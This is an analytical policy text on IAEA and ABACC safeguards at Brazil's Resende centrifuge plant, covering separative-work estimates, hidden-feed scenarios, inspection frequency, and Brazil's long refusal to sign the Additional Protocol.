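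ABACC developed its own way of taking the samples. Inspectors normally collect the gas in a steel tube and must ship it, still reactive, to a laboratory. In the ABACC-Cristallini method, the gas turns into at most a few hundred milligrams of solid on alumina pellets in a small plastic tube. In tests at several laboratories, it gave isotope ratios within about 0.02% of those from the standard method, far closer than needed to tell reactor fuel from bomb material. ABACC first used the method in a routine inspection in 2024, at an enrichment plant it did not name, and was still seeking the IAEA's approval for routine use.

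Inspectors can measure or sample only the piping that the lowered panels leave in view, so they can do neither with a pipe that runs entirely behind the panels.

Swipe samples make up for part of that loss. Tiny leaks release particles that drift past a panel and settle on floors and equipment, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle. ABACC collected 56 such samples in Argentina and Brazil in 2024. Swipe sampling is a good way to detect highly enriched uranium, though the results take time. It can't reveal undeclared feed, because a particle of 3.5% enriched uranium made in secret looks the same as one made openly.

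### Visits without warning

ABACC and the IAEA make unannounced inspections at Brazilian enrichment plants, together or separately. Inspectors check the visible pipes and valves against reference photographs, as under the Hexapartite scheme. The lack of warning also makes the other methods harder to evade, because an operator has little time to disconnect an unreported cylinder or put pipes back where they were.

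A visitor to Resende sees the tubes that lead into and out of the centrifuges, rather than the rows of complete casings visible at a Urenco plant. Since each machine needs its own tubes, an inspector can probably still count the machines, but cannot tell how large they are or whether another pipe joins them lower down.

ABACC's inspectors at Resende are Argentines who work in their own country's nuclear industry between missions. Plant staff accompany them throughout. Argentina has an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, so the panels also hide Brazil's design from neighbors who might be able to use it. Accounts of the 2004 dispute usually treat the panels as hiding the design only from the IAEA.

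### How much separative work a bomb takes

To see how well all this works, one has to know how much the plant could do if its operator cheated. The standard formula for separative work is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, T and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, tails and feed, and x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. The formula therefore measures how much purer the uranium is overall after enrichment, counting the tails as well as the product. Conservation of uranium-235 gives F = P(x_P − x_T)/(x_F − x_T), and T = F − P.

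Palmer and Milhollin assumed that a bomb needs 16 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93.5%. With natural feed at 0.711% and tails at 0.3%, each kilogram takes about 201 SWU to produce, so a bomb takes about 3,200 SWU. With tails at 0.2% it takes about 3,800, and their figure of roughly 3,500 falls between the two. They expected the first cascade to perform 20,000 SWU a year. Dividing that by 3,500 gives 5.7, hence their "five to six" warheads a year.

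The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, while the 16 kilograms of uranium metal in Palmer and Milhollin's estimate contain 15. With the IAEA's amount, the formula gives about 5,400 SWU per bomb, the same number Boyer and colleagues use. At that rate, 20,000 SWU would be enough for three or four bombs.

The same numbers show how often inspectors need to come. A plant with a capacity of 20,000 SWU a year performs about 55 SWU a day. It would need over three months to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium-235 from natural uranium, but only about 22 days from uranium already enriched to 5%, which takes about 1,200 more SWU. Boyer and colleagues conclude in their paper on inspection frequency that unannounced visits can catch such production only if it takes about 20 to 30 days, and that only small plants are that slow. A plant with a capacity of 52,000 SWU a year,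 which INB now says it has available, would need 38 days from natural uranium and 8 or 9 from 5% stock.

These times are too short, because they assume the operator converts every machine at once and leave out the work of changing the pipes. Still, surprise visits are a weaker safeguard for the plant Brazil has now than for the one it was opening in 2004, when they were reasonable. The cameras and seals at the cylinder stations have become more important, because the operator would have to bring the stock of 5% uranium back to the feed line to reuse it.

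### A hidden tenth

Undeclared feed is the harder problem. Palmer and Milhollin's main objection was that inspectors could hardly be sure the screened centrifuges were not connected to a hidden supply of uranium. With such a supply, Brazil could stockpile enriched uranium while the inspectors believed the plant was less efficient than it was. They wrote that "no one would be the wiser", because nothing obliges Brazil to enrich any particular amount.

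Boyer and colleagues found the same gap in the Hexapartite approach, which has no panels. It was designed to detect highly enriched uranium and the removal of declared uranium, and it did not explicitly deal with undeclared feed. The IAEA later tried to close the gap with random inspections and a "mailbox". The operator files a record of cylinder movements in the mailbox and cannot change it afterward, and does not know whether inspectors are about to check it. The agency tested the idea at Urenco's plant in Gronau, Germany. It is not clear whether Resende has a mailbox.

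Suppose Brazil hides a tenth of the capacity Palmer and Milhollin expected, or 2,000 SWU a year, and feeds those machines undeclared natural uranium. The product is enriched to 3.5% uranium-235, and the tails contain 0.3%. By the formula, each kilogram of product takes 7.8 kilograms of feed and 4.34 SWU. The hidden machines would make about 460 kilograms of product a year, containing about 16 kilograms of uranium-235. They would use 3.6 tonnes of feed a year, less than half of one standard feed cylinder.

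The hidden output grows in proportion to the plant. The table compares the yield from a tenth of its capacity with the IAEA's 75-kilogram detection goal:

| Plant capacity (SWU a year) | Hidden capacity | Undeclared 3.5% uranium | Uranium-235 in it | Share of 75 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (roughly Aramar in 1995) | 800 | 180 kg | 6 kg | 9% |
| 20,000 (first cascade, as critics estimated it) | 2,000 | 460 kg | 16 kg | 22% |
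| 52,000 (Resende, available in 2023) | 5,200 | 1,200 kg | 42 kg | 56% |
| 100,000 (critics' forecast for 2010) | 10,000 | 2,300 kg | 81 kg | 108% |
| 200,000 (critics' forecast for 2014) | 20,000 | 4,600 kg | 161 kg | 215% |

A tenth is an arbitrary share, and a fixed amount may be more useful. To reach 75 kilograms in a year, an operator would have to hide about 9,300 SWU, whatever the plant's size. That is more than Aramar's entire capacity, nearly half the capacity of a 20,000-SWU plant and under 5% of the capacity of a 200,000-SWU plant. Someone might well notice a plant doing half the work it should, but a 5% shortfall could pass as ordinary wear.

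The critics were therefore right that the IAEA could not simply accept at a large plant what it could accept at the pilot plant. At 16 kilograms a year, the smaller hidden stock would reach 75 kilograms in less than five years, and if the IAEA missed it in the first year, there is no particular reason to think it would find it in the fifth. All of it would still be reactor-grade, so Brazil would need to enrich it further, either in the same hall, where pipe measurements and swipes might reveal it, or at a second site that safeguards at Resende would not cover.

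They were less clearly right to blame the panels, because an operator can also understate what uncovered machines can do, as critics of the Hexapartite scheme had complained. The panels kept inspectors from roughly estimating each machine's power and from seeing the lower piping, where an extra line might join. The September 2004 offer to lower the panels restored the view of the upper tubes, so part of the objection was out of date by the time *Science* printed it in October. The remaining objection was that a pipe could enter and leave the hall without appearing above a panel, in the construction photographs or on the plans.

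Any undeclared feed would also have had to come from a Brazilian conversion plant or from imports that a foreign supplier had already weighed. In 2005 Brazil was still sending its uranium abroad to be converted into hexafluoride. Squassoni and Fite mention two conversion plants under construction, one on the Resende site and a pilot plant in Iperó, where Aramar is. ABACC and the IAEA now make random inspections at short notice at Brazil's conversion and fuel fabrication facilities. For the small case in the table, a conversion plant would need to divert only 3.6 tonnes a year. At 200,000 SWU the feed comes to 36 tonnes, which is a lot for a pilot plant like the one in Iperó to make without declaring it. Undeclared feed therefore gets harder to hide as the enrichment plant grows, even though the cascade hall gets harder to check.

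### From one cascade to ten

Brazil built the plant much more slowly than its officials or critics had expected. In 2006 it was supposed to supply 60% of the fuel needs of Angra 1 and Angra 2, and INB planned to reach full capacity in 2015. The seventh cascade raised capacity by a quarter, to about half the yearly needs of Angra 1 alone, according to World Nuclear News' *Brazil increases uranium enrichment capacity*. The ninth began operating in November 2021. INB inaugurated the tenth on 25 November 2022, completing the first phase and raising capacity to 70% of Angra 1's needs, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

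Angra 1 is the smaller of the two reactors, and judging by their power, 70% of its needs is a little under a quarter of what both use. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Push for Uranium Enrichment* gives a lower figure, 40% of Angra 1's needs, and reports that the remaining work goes abroad, mainly to Russia.

Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between what INB installed and what still works. INB's report for 2023, which Correio da Manhã (2024) printed, puts the plant's nominal capacity at about 70,000 SWU a year and its available capacity at 52,000. Some centrifuges in the first cascades had been running continuously for more than ten years and had lost output. Some auxiliary systems were older than the plant because INB had reused them from the German jet-nozzle project of the 1980s. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Tenth centrifuge cascade is added at the Resende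 plant* (2022) gives an independent estimate of 50,000 SWU a year.

The plant's ten cascades have a total capacity of 70,000 SWU, an average of 7,000 each. Palmer and Milhollin's estimate of 20,000 SWU for the first cascade was probably about three times too high, unless it described the whole first module of four cascades. On INB's numbers, the first cascade could have made enough material for one or two bombs a year if Brazil had used it for nothing else. The plant has never come close to 200,000 SWU, the capacity at which Palmer and Milhollin's hidden-feed argument is strongest.

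INB's actual output in 2022 was only 3,142 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contained about 2,100 kilograms of uranium. Assuming tails of 0.3%, producing it took roughly 9,000 SWU if the product was nearer 3.5% and 15,000 if it was nearer 5%. The machines could probably have done 50,000, more than three times as much. At 3.5%, the entire year's product contained about 74 kilograms of uranium-235, or about one significant quantity, so an operator would have had to divert all of it to get that much from declared production.

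For undeclared feed, the idle machines matter more. Inspectors at some plants compare the work implied by the declared uranium with the plant's capacity. At Resende in 2022, that comparison would have shown a gap of at least about 37,000 SWU, four times the amount needed to make 75 kilograms. The hidden tenth in the critics' scenario is small by comparison.

INB says the plant ran below capacity because natural uranium hexafluoride was hard to buy anywhere in the world. This seems plausible, and it also makes secret production less likely, because using all the idle capacity would have taken more than 60 tonnes of the same material. But if a plant is usually short of feed, inspectors cannot conclude much from its running below capacity.

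In 2023 INB got around the shortage by feeding the cascades with depleted uranium for the first time, and raised output to 8,075 kilograms of hexafluoride. This makes the comparison even harder, because making a kilogram of 3.5% uranium from feed at 0.3%, with tails at 0.2%, takes over 10 SWU instead of a little over 4. The 2023 output could therefore represent anything from about 24,000 SWU to all that the plant had available. Inspectors can settle the question if they have good samples of the feed and tails, but their handheld detectors are least accurate on tails.

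### Later machines and a second phase

The 2004 deal reportedly required new casings for every module after the first. INB has since built six more cascades, but it isn't publicly known whether their machines have redesigned casings or stand behind panels. Guilherme Dionízio, a vice-admiral at the navy's technology center, said at the 2022 inauguration that the center had improved the centrifuges' performance over the life of its contract with INB. So the navy was changing its machines, and it could have changed the casings at the same time. In 2010, Boyer and colleagues still described Brazil's inspection arrangement as different from Urenco's. This is some evidence that inspectors did not yet have full visual access, but the difference could equally have concerned only the first module.

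INB was also modernizing cascades 2 and 3 in 2023, both in the first module, which Brazil was allowed to keep covered. If INB is replacing the old centrifuges there with ones in redesigned casings, Brazil should no longer need the panels. INB does not describe the work in enough detail to tell whether it is.

The second phase would add 30 cascades, with what INB calls a new generation of centrifuges. According to Nuclear Engineering International, INB hired Amazul, a defense technology company, to do the engineering, and aimed to supply Angra 1 and Angra 2 completely by 2033 and the unfinished Angra 3 by 2037. Forty cascades like the present ones would have a nominal capacity of 280,000 SWU, so the plant would exceed the capacity in the bottom row of the table even without better machines. An operator could then secretly produce 75 kilograms of uranium-235 by hiding about 3% of the plant's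 capacity.

A shortage of money is holding the project back. The Rio Times reports that INB lacks the funds and has started a program called Pró-Urânio. In May 2026 Correio da Manhã (2026) quoted an INB manager as saying that the company needed investment and partnerships to meet demand and was still working with Amazul.

If INB builds it, the IAEA will need something better than surprise visits. For large plants, Boyer and colleagues propose instruments that run without an inspector present, including enrichment monitors on the header pipes, links to the operator's own scales and a system for tracking cylinders. Goldston, Walker and Glaser argue for similar devices. They calculated that one 500,000-SWU unit of a large plant, if suitably rearranged, could make enough weapons-usable uranium for 17 bombs in a month.

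Such instruments would suit a government that wants to keep its machines covered, since none of them needs a view of a centrifuge. But they record how the plant runs, which operators also like to keep secret. Boyer and colleagues suggest that the system could send Vienna only a colored signal each day, from green for normal to red for a loss of data so serious that inspectors can no longer verify anything. They admit that a green signal would not let headquarters check that the instruments had worked properly. The instruments would also miss any flow through a hidden pipe that bypassed the monitored headers.

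### What the inspectors have reported

Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, counts more than 3,500 ABACC inspections in Argentina and Brazil since the agency began. More than 350 were unannounced, and most of those were done with the IAEA. Marzo, who was ABACC's secretary in 2024, complains that the IAEA has never seriously discussed how to use ABACC's findings in its own evaluations. That may be reassuring for a covered plant, because it suggests the IAEA has not handed the checking to an agency that Brazil partly runs.

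In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections in Argentina and Brazil. Of its 17 unannounced inspections, 15 were in Brazil. It does not publish a count for each plant. Brazil has three enrichment facilities under safeguards, Resende and two at Aramar. If they shared the unannounced inspections equally, Resende had five, or about one every ten weeks. Five a year is toward the low end of the range in the Hexapartite scheme, and ten weeks is nearly twice the 38 days in which the available machines could, in the worst case, make a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium. Announced inspections and visits to verify the design fill some of the gaps.

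In its 2024 figures, ABACC groups inspections called "Short Notice Visual Access" with other short-notice and interim inspections, for a combined total of 27 in Brazil. The name suggests that inspectors go to a facility specifically to look at it, but ABACC does not explain which facility or what they may see there.

The routine has continued since. In 2025 ABACC had 45 cameras installed in the two countries and collected 45 samples. That December, six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA took a course on the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, including practical training at Resende. Speakers from the navy's technology center and INB, the owners of the secret, helped teach it. *Do minério ao reator* (Correio da Manhã, August 2026), based on a reporter's tour of the site, says the IAEA inspects it regularly. On 3 November, officials of the IAEA, ABACC and both governments met in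 Rio de Janeiro for the annual review of the Quadripartite Agreement.

ABACC concluded for 2024 that it had no evidence of Brazil or Argentina breaking its commitments. The conclusion covers all 75 facilities together and includes no separate finding for Resende. It is strongest for declared uranium, where weighing and sampling leave little room for error. It is weaker for a hidden supply, because inspectors could find no evidence of one even if it existed.

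## Brazil and the Additional Protocol, 1997 to 2026

Inspectors at Resende can account closely for the uranium Brazil declares, but they have few ways to find any it does not declare. The IAEA learned how serious this weakness was in the early 1990s, when it discovered secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center, inspectors had regularly visited the declared reactors while engineers worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Governments negotiated the Additional Protocol in response, and the IAEA's board approved the model text in May 1997, the year before Brazil joined the NPT.

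### What the protocol adds

Under a basic safeguards agreement, inspectors visit places that hold nuclear material. Under the protocol, a state also has to describe parts of its program that hold none. It reports on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no uranium, every building at its nuclear sites, workshops that make centrifuge rotors or assemble the machines, trade in specialized equipment, and its plans for the next ten years.

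The IAEA can then ask to see these places, normally with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site can ask to enter another building there with two hours' notice. The agency can also ask to take environmental samples at a specific place the state never declared. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's question in some other way. The model text also bars inspectors from checking declarations mechanically or routinely, and requires the board's approval before they sample air, water or soil over a wide area.

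The protocol would reach both ends of the supply chain that a secret enrichment effort in Brazil would need, starting with the mines. Kassenova, Florentino and Spektor, in a survey of Brazil's nuclear sector as it stood in December 2019, estimate that the mine at Caetité produced about 3,700 tonnes of uranium oxide in total. Mining there ran from 1999 to 2014, an average of roughly 210 tonnes of uranium a year. Hiding a tenth of a 20,000-SWU plant would take 3.6 tonnes of undeclared feed a year, less than 2% of that average. The protocol would probably not catch so small a loss by itself, because it requires states to report a mine's location, capacity and yearly production but not detailed accounts.

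Information about centrifuge workshops would reveal more, because a secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges. In Brazil, the navy's technology center supplies them. If Brazil had to declare the scale of its centrifuge production, the IAEA could compare the number of machines built with the number installed at Resende and Aramar. Brazil's present agreement does not require this declaration.

The protocol would not necessarily require Brazil to remove the panels at Resende. It gives inspectors access to any place on a site, including the cascade hall, but it also lets a state ask for limits on what they see.

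### What the IAEA can conclude

Each year the IAEA publishes a finding on every state it inspects. The strongest, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws it only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and only after it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. For 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, including Brazil, it could conclude in 2023 only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

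The weaker finding reflects how little the agency can see and is not an accusation. A country with nothing to hide gets the same finding as one with a well-hidden plant. The IAEA can also demand a special inspection of an undeclared site in such countries, but it has hardly ever done so because the demand amounts to a public accusation. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

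A state that signs a protocol does not immediately receive the IAEA's broader conclusion. The agency drew that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements in force in 2024. For 2025 the number was still 75, and evaluations were continuing for 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the agency's board in June. Brazil could therefore sign and wait years for any change in the IAEA's findings about it.

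Brazil might eventually get fewer inspections in exchange for accepting the protocol. Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion, it can relax some routine checks on declared material, because anyone who stole the material would also need a secret plant to use it. For example, the target for the chance of catching a theft at an enrichment plant falls from 50% to 20%.

The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, and Guinea and Somalia brought the total to 146 in 2026. Apart from Brazil, every state with a commercial enrichment industry either has a protocol in force or already has nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers have their own versions of the protocol.

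### Managed access and industrial secrets

Brazilian officials said in 2004 that inspectors might expose the country's technology, an objection the protocol's negotiators had anticipated. Article 7 of the model text requires the IAEA to arrange "managed access" if a state requests it to prevent the spread of information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The state can tell the agency in advance which places may need such treatment. In practice, inspectors might follow a set route, look at covered equipment, or use an instrument that gives only a yes or no answer.

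Article 7 lets a state negotiate how inspectors examine a place, but the arrangements must not stop the agency from doing what it needs to do to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material or activities.

The panels at Resende are effectively a form of managed access. Brazil obtained them under its existing agreement, without an Additional Protocol. Article 7 of the protocol, which covers managed access, would have confirmed in writing a right Brazil was then struggling to establish, so it should seemingly have appealed to Brazil. Brazilian officials were interested enough to ask American officials, around the time of the dispute, about managed access and about the "national security exclusion" in the American protocol.

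One reason it did not satisfy them is that the protocol would have opened more places to inspectors, including workshops where technicians assemble the centrifuges. At Resende, casings hide the rotors and bearings, and panels hide most of the casings. In a workshop, the same parts may lie uncovered on a bench. Brazil spent nine months negotiating what inspectors could see in one hall, and its new panels there stayed up permanently. Before a workshop visit, Brazil would have a day to prepare, or two hours if the inspectors were already on the site.

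Brazil would also have to declare information that covering its centrifuges does not conceal, such as how many machines a workshop can make. The agency could ask Brazil to confirm what specialized equipment it had imported. That could have been awkward, because the program sometimes hid from its suppliers what their products were for.

The other reason is that the navy's secrets are not only commercial. Military secrecy as such is not one of the three grounds in Article 7. The centrifuge design that Brazil's navy wants to protect fits the article well, but the navy is also developing a submarine reactor at the same research center. Details of the reactor's power or noise would matter to a foreign navy without being commercially sensitive or useful for making a bomb. A state could try to present them as a matter of physical protection, though the IAEA might not agree.

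The United States' own Additional Protocol, which the Senate approved on 31 March 2004, four days before the *Washington Post* reported on Resende, excludes any case in which inspectors would gain access to activities of direct national security significance. This exclusion goes further than managed access, which limits what inspectors may do in a place, because it lets the government keep them out. Taken together, the Brazilians' questions suggest that they wanted to know whether they could have a similar exclusion.

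Brazil could not have the same exclusion as the United States because the treaty treats the two countries differently. The United States may legally have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA does not need to establish that none of its uranium has gone into them. Washington accepted its protocol voluntarily, largely to show other countries that the burden was bearable. In a country that has promised never to make weapons, a government could hide a weapons program inside the exclusion. This argument is legally sound, but it was unlikely to persuade Brazilians whose main complaint was that the rules favored countries with nuclear weapons.

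The narrower worry, that an inspector might pass secrets to a competitor, has less evidence to support it, since nobody has publicly identified a case of an IAEA inspector leaking a centrifuge design. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands make or run centrifuges at least as valuable as Brazil's, and all three have Additional Protocols in force.

### From "not yet" to "not until"

Brazil's ambassador in Washington, Roberto Abdenur, said on 14 May 2004 that Brazil had never refused to sign the protocol and was carefully reviewing the text, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections* (2004). But he objected to making the protocol a universal standard and called it "not a one-size-fits-all agreement". He also wanted other governments to acknowledge that Brazil was in a "special situation", as a country that had ended its nuclear weapons program.

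The second claim is a weak argument for lighter inspection, because a country with a past program has people who remember how it worked, which gives inspectors more to ask about. South Africa, which built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, brought its Additional Protocol into force in 2002.

In October the foreign minister, Celso Amorim, gave a more concrete reason. Standing beside Colin Powell, he said that Brazil had nothing to hide but would delay signing because it did not want to reveal its technological advances at that moment, Agência Brasil reported (Marra 2004, *Amorim*). That reason could expire, since the government could in principle have signed once Brazil had patented its design, new machines had replaced it, or the IAEA had agreed how to protect it.

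In December the G8 sent Amorim a letter urging Brazil to accept the protocol and offering help in negotiating with the IAEA. Santiago Mourão, the Foreign Ministry official who had followed the Resende talks, replied in January 2005. According to U.S. Embassy Brasilia's unclassified cable *IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocol* (2005), he said that Brazil was not against the protocol and was assessing its effect on Brazilian enterprises. He doubted that Brazil would ask for the help. He said it would make no gesture before the NPT review conference in May and would probably return to the subject with the IAEA only afterward. He also said the government was setting up an interagency review panel led by the nuclear energy commission.

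The review did not lead Brazil to sign the protocol. In December 2008 the government of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva published a National Defence Strategy that named nuclear, space and cyber technology as the country's three strategic sectors. The strategy committed Brazil not to accept additions to the NPT that widened its restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament, which it called the treaty's central premise. Brazilian officials had linked new restrictions to disarmament before, but the strategy made that link a published policy, with a condition that Brazil could not meet on its own.

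Brazil also became wary that the IAEA might achieve the protocol's results by another route. Around 2012 the agency was promoting its "State-Level Concept", under which it evaluates a country as a whole, using all available information, instead of one plant at a time. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, reports that Brazil asked how the agency would use open sources and information from other governments, and objected to subjective factors such as a state's "level of cooperation with the Agency". The agency replied that the concept created no new obligations and did not substitute for the protocol. Brazil considered this assurance critically important and was largely satisfied by it, but continued to watch how the agency applied the concept.

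### The 2011 suppliers' rule

Meanwhile Brazil had won a concession in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now 48 states that coordinate their nuclear exports. For years the group had asked its members only to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 2011 it set specific criteria, and the United States wanted an Additional Protocol to be one of them. The group decides by consensus, so Brazil and Argentina, both members, could insist on different wording.

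The guideline tells suppliers to authorize such exports only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", applies appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA. These agreements can include a regional accounting arrangement approved by the IAEA's board, wording that was written to fit ABACC.

The two sides have read the sentence differently ever since. Brazil's Foreign Ministry said the group now recognized ABACC's safeguards as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol". The group's chairman, Piet de Klerk, said the protocol was the norm for such exports. Kassenova agrees with the analysts who see an expectation that Brazil and Argentina will eventually sign. The words "pending this" support her reading, because they imply that the protocol has not been replaced. But the guideline has no deadline,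 and after fifteen years its effect is much the same as if ABACC's safeguards were an alternative to the protocol.

The exception brought Brazil little practical gain, since the country had already built its own centrifuges and was not trying to buy a foreign plant. It mattered more for Brazil's standing, because without it the group would have formally listed Brazil among the countries too lightly inspected to buy enrichment equipment.

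### Disarmament first

The condition in the 2008 strategy is based on the bargain in the NPT. Countries without nuclear weapons joined the treaty, and in return the five recognized nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in good faith. Brazil argues that it kept its side, that the nuclear powers have not, and that it should not take on further duties while they delay. Recent events have not weakened this complaint. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

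Supporters of the protocol reply that it adds no new restriction. Brazil has already promised not to make weapons and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the protocol gives the IAEA better means of checking that promise. This argument is persuasive about the protocol's purpose but less so about its burden, because the duty to report on workshops and research is new.

Brazil's refusal also has little chance of producing disarmament. No nuclear power is likely to give up warheads in return for access to Brazilian mines, and nearly 20 years of refusal have had no visible effect on any country's arsenal. The refusal has failed as a bargaining position. It works better as a protest, which does Brazil little harm as long as the protocol is voluntary.

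Kassenova doubts that disarmament is the main concern. She thinks Brazil and Argentina worry more that rich countries will use nonproliferation rules to restrict their access to technology, as suppliers did in the 1970s and 1980s. She notes that South American governments, after decades of peace, tend to see nuclear proliferation as a remote danger compared with smuggling, crime or economic instability. On this account, Brazil has little to gain from a stronger system.

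The treatment of India strengthened the complaint about double standards. India never joined the NPT and has nuclear weapons, but in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the usual rules on nuclear trade. India's additional protocol, which the IAEA approved in 2009, does not require reports on fuel-cycle research, imports or uranium production, and gives inspectors no right to visit undeclared places. Brazil has promised never to build a bomb, yet its critics want it to sign a considerably more demanding protocol than India's.

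### Whether ABACC is enough

Brazil's strongest argument is that it already submits to more than most countries do, since ABACC's Argentine inspectors check its plants alongside the IAEA's.

But ABACC checks only what the two governments declare. Kassenova suggests that Brazil and Argentina could extend its mandate to cover undeclared material and activities, which means it has no such mandate now. Two inspectorates visiting the same declared plant will catch more errors there than one would, but neither can search for an undeclared plant. Argentine inspectors may know a great deal informally about Brazil's industry, and a neighbor's experts might notice unusual purchases or missing colleagues. That knowledge is useful to Argentina, but it gives other governments, including those of Brazil's eight other South American neighbors, nothing they can check.

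Opponents of the protocol also say that signing would destroy the regional system. When Argentina's government reopened the question in 2016, a group of Argentine academics and specialists called Grupo Convergencia said that moving ahead without Brazil would end 25 years of joint safeguards.

Europe's experience suggests otherwise. Euratom, the model for ABACC, is a party to its members' protocols with the IAEA, which came into force on 30 April 2004, the month Brazil's dispute became public. Euratom still runs its own inspections. Grupo Convergencia had a better point about one partner acting alone. If only one had a protocol, the IAEA would draw different conclusions about two countries that share an inspection system, and the country without one would face more questions.

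Kassenova argues that ABACC could gain from the protocol by doing part of the work it requires. The IAEA has reason to welcome the help, because the number of plants under safeguards has grown much faster than its budget. Brazil and Argentina would keep a regional body with a role no other inspectorate outside Europe has, but they would have to let its inspectors into places neither country has opened to the other.

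### Fuel for a submarine

The navy's nuclear-powered submarine makes the protocol harder for Brazil to accept and increases the IAEA's interest in it. The NPT bans nuclear weapons but not nuclear engines for warships. The submarine's fuel is still nuclear material, though, and inspectors cannot count it while the vessel is submerged. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement provides "special procedures" for this case.

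Brazil must first tell the IAEA that it intends to use safeguarded uranium for propulsion, and confirm that the uranium will not go into weapons while special procedures apply. It then negotiates an arrangement with the agency that sets out, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which those procedures replace the ordinary ones. Brazil keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and ordinary safeguards resume as soon as the uranium goes back to any other use. The arrangement covers timing, procedures and reporting, but it may not require the agency's approval of the military activity or access to classified knowledge about it.

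Most countries' agreements contain a similar clause but call it the "non-application" of safeguards. The Brazilian version implies that some checks continue, and Brazil has stressed the difference. How much checking continues depends on when the special procedures begin. They could start when uranium leaves the enrichment plant, when the navy turns it into fuel, or only when technicians load the fuel into a reactor. An early start would protect more of the fuel's design, which can reveal how a reactor performs, but it would also keep more uranium out of ordinary inspection for longer. The agency has never concluded such an arrangement, so whatever it accepts from Brazil will become a model.

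By June 2022, Brazil had formally asked the IAEA to open discussions. The European Union's June 2026 statement mentions continuing consultations with unnamed states that plan naval propulsion programs. Brazil and Australia have both opened such talks, so Brazil's were probably still under way. The delay has not yet held up the submarine, which has had other problems. In 2016, Kassenova expected a corruption investigation involving several major contractors to slow its construction.

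Defenders of Brazil's position fear that the protocol would let inspectors move freely through the submarine program, and the fear has some basis. The protocol's definition of fuel-cycle research includes reactor development, so the navy would have to describe some of that work. Article 13 would not automatically protect the laboratories, because it covers uranium in use for propulsion, not every building where engineers design the reactor. Managed access would address only part of the concern.

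Australia shows that a country can have both a protocol and a submarine project. Its protocol has been in force since December 1997, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). But Australia expects to receive sealed reactors from its allies and does not plan to enrich uranium or make the fuel, so inspectors there could come across far fewer secrets than in Brazil, which makes the centrifuges, the fuel and the reactor.

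The same self-sufficiency is why the IAEA needs more from Brazil. If some of Brazil's enriched uranium leaves ordinary inspection for years, the agency will want to know that no undeclared plant exists that could enrich it further. Without a protocol, it cannot determine whether such a plant exists. Brazil could reduce the problem by agreeing to keep the fuel sealed and counted until it enters the reactor, but that would not help the agency detect a hidden plant.

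### Argentina's hesitation

Brazil's refusal is easier to maintain because Argentina has refused too. Argentina is not on the IAEA's list of states with protocols at the end of 2024, nor among the states that the EU congratulated in June 2026 for joining in 2025 and 2026. In an analysis updated on 1 September 2026, the Arms Control Association (2026) still described the United States as encouraging Brazil and Argentina to adopt protocols.

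Argentina has more to gain from signing than Brazil. It exports research reactors, and buyers and their neighbors may care how closely the IAEA inspects the seller. Advisers to President Mauricio Macri, who took office in December 2015, thought a protocol would serve Argentina's interests. Argentina would have preferred a joint decision with Brazil, but Kassenova did not rule out Argentina signing first. It did not sign under Macri or his successor, and it has not signed under Javier Milei, who has aligned Argentina closely with Washington since December 2023.

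If Argentina signed the Additional Protocol without Brazil, Brazil would still qualify under the suppliers' rule, because ABACC would still exist. But Brazil could no longer claim that the two countries best placed to judge ABACC both consider it sufficient.

### The Saudi arrangement

The strongest recent support for Brazil's refusal has come, unintentionally, from the United States, which signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 that does not require an Additional Protocol. The Saudis had long refused one. A commentary on Just Security, an American law and policy site, mentions their concern that inspectors could visit sensitive government or cultural sites. That concern is about the state's privacy, whereas Brazil's is about its centrifuges.

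The U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement could lead to enrichment in Saudi Arabia. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the two countries will spend two years studying whether enrichment there would make commercial sense. One option is a plant that Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff could not learn the technology. The Arms Control Association points out that such a "black box" might still reveal some of it, because Saudi Arabia would have to describe the plant to the IAEA and the operator would therefore have to tell the Saudis something about it. At Resende, by contrast, Brazil both owns the secret technology and makes the declaration to the IAEA.

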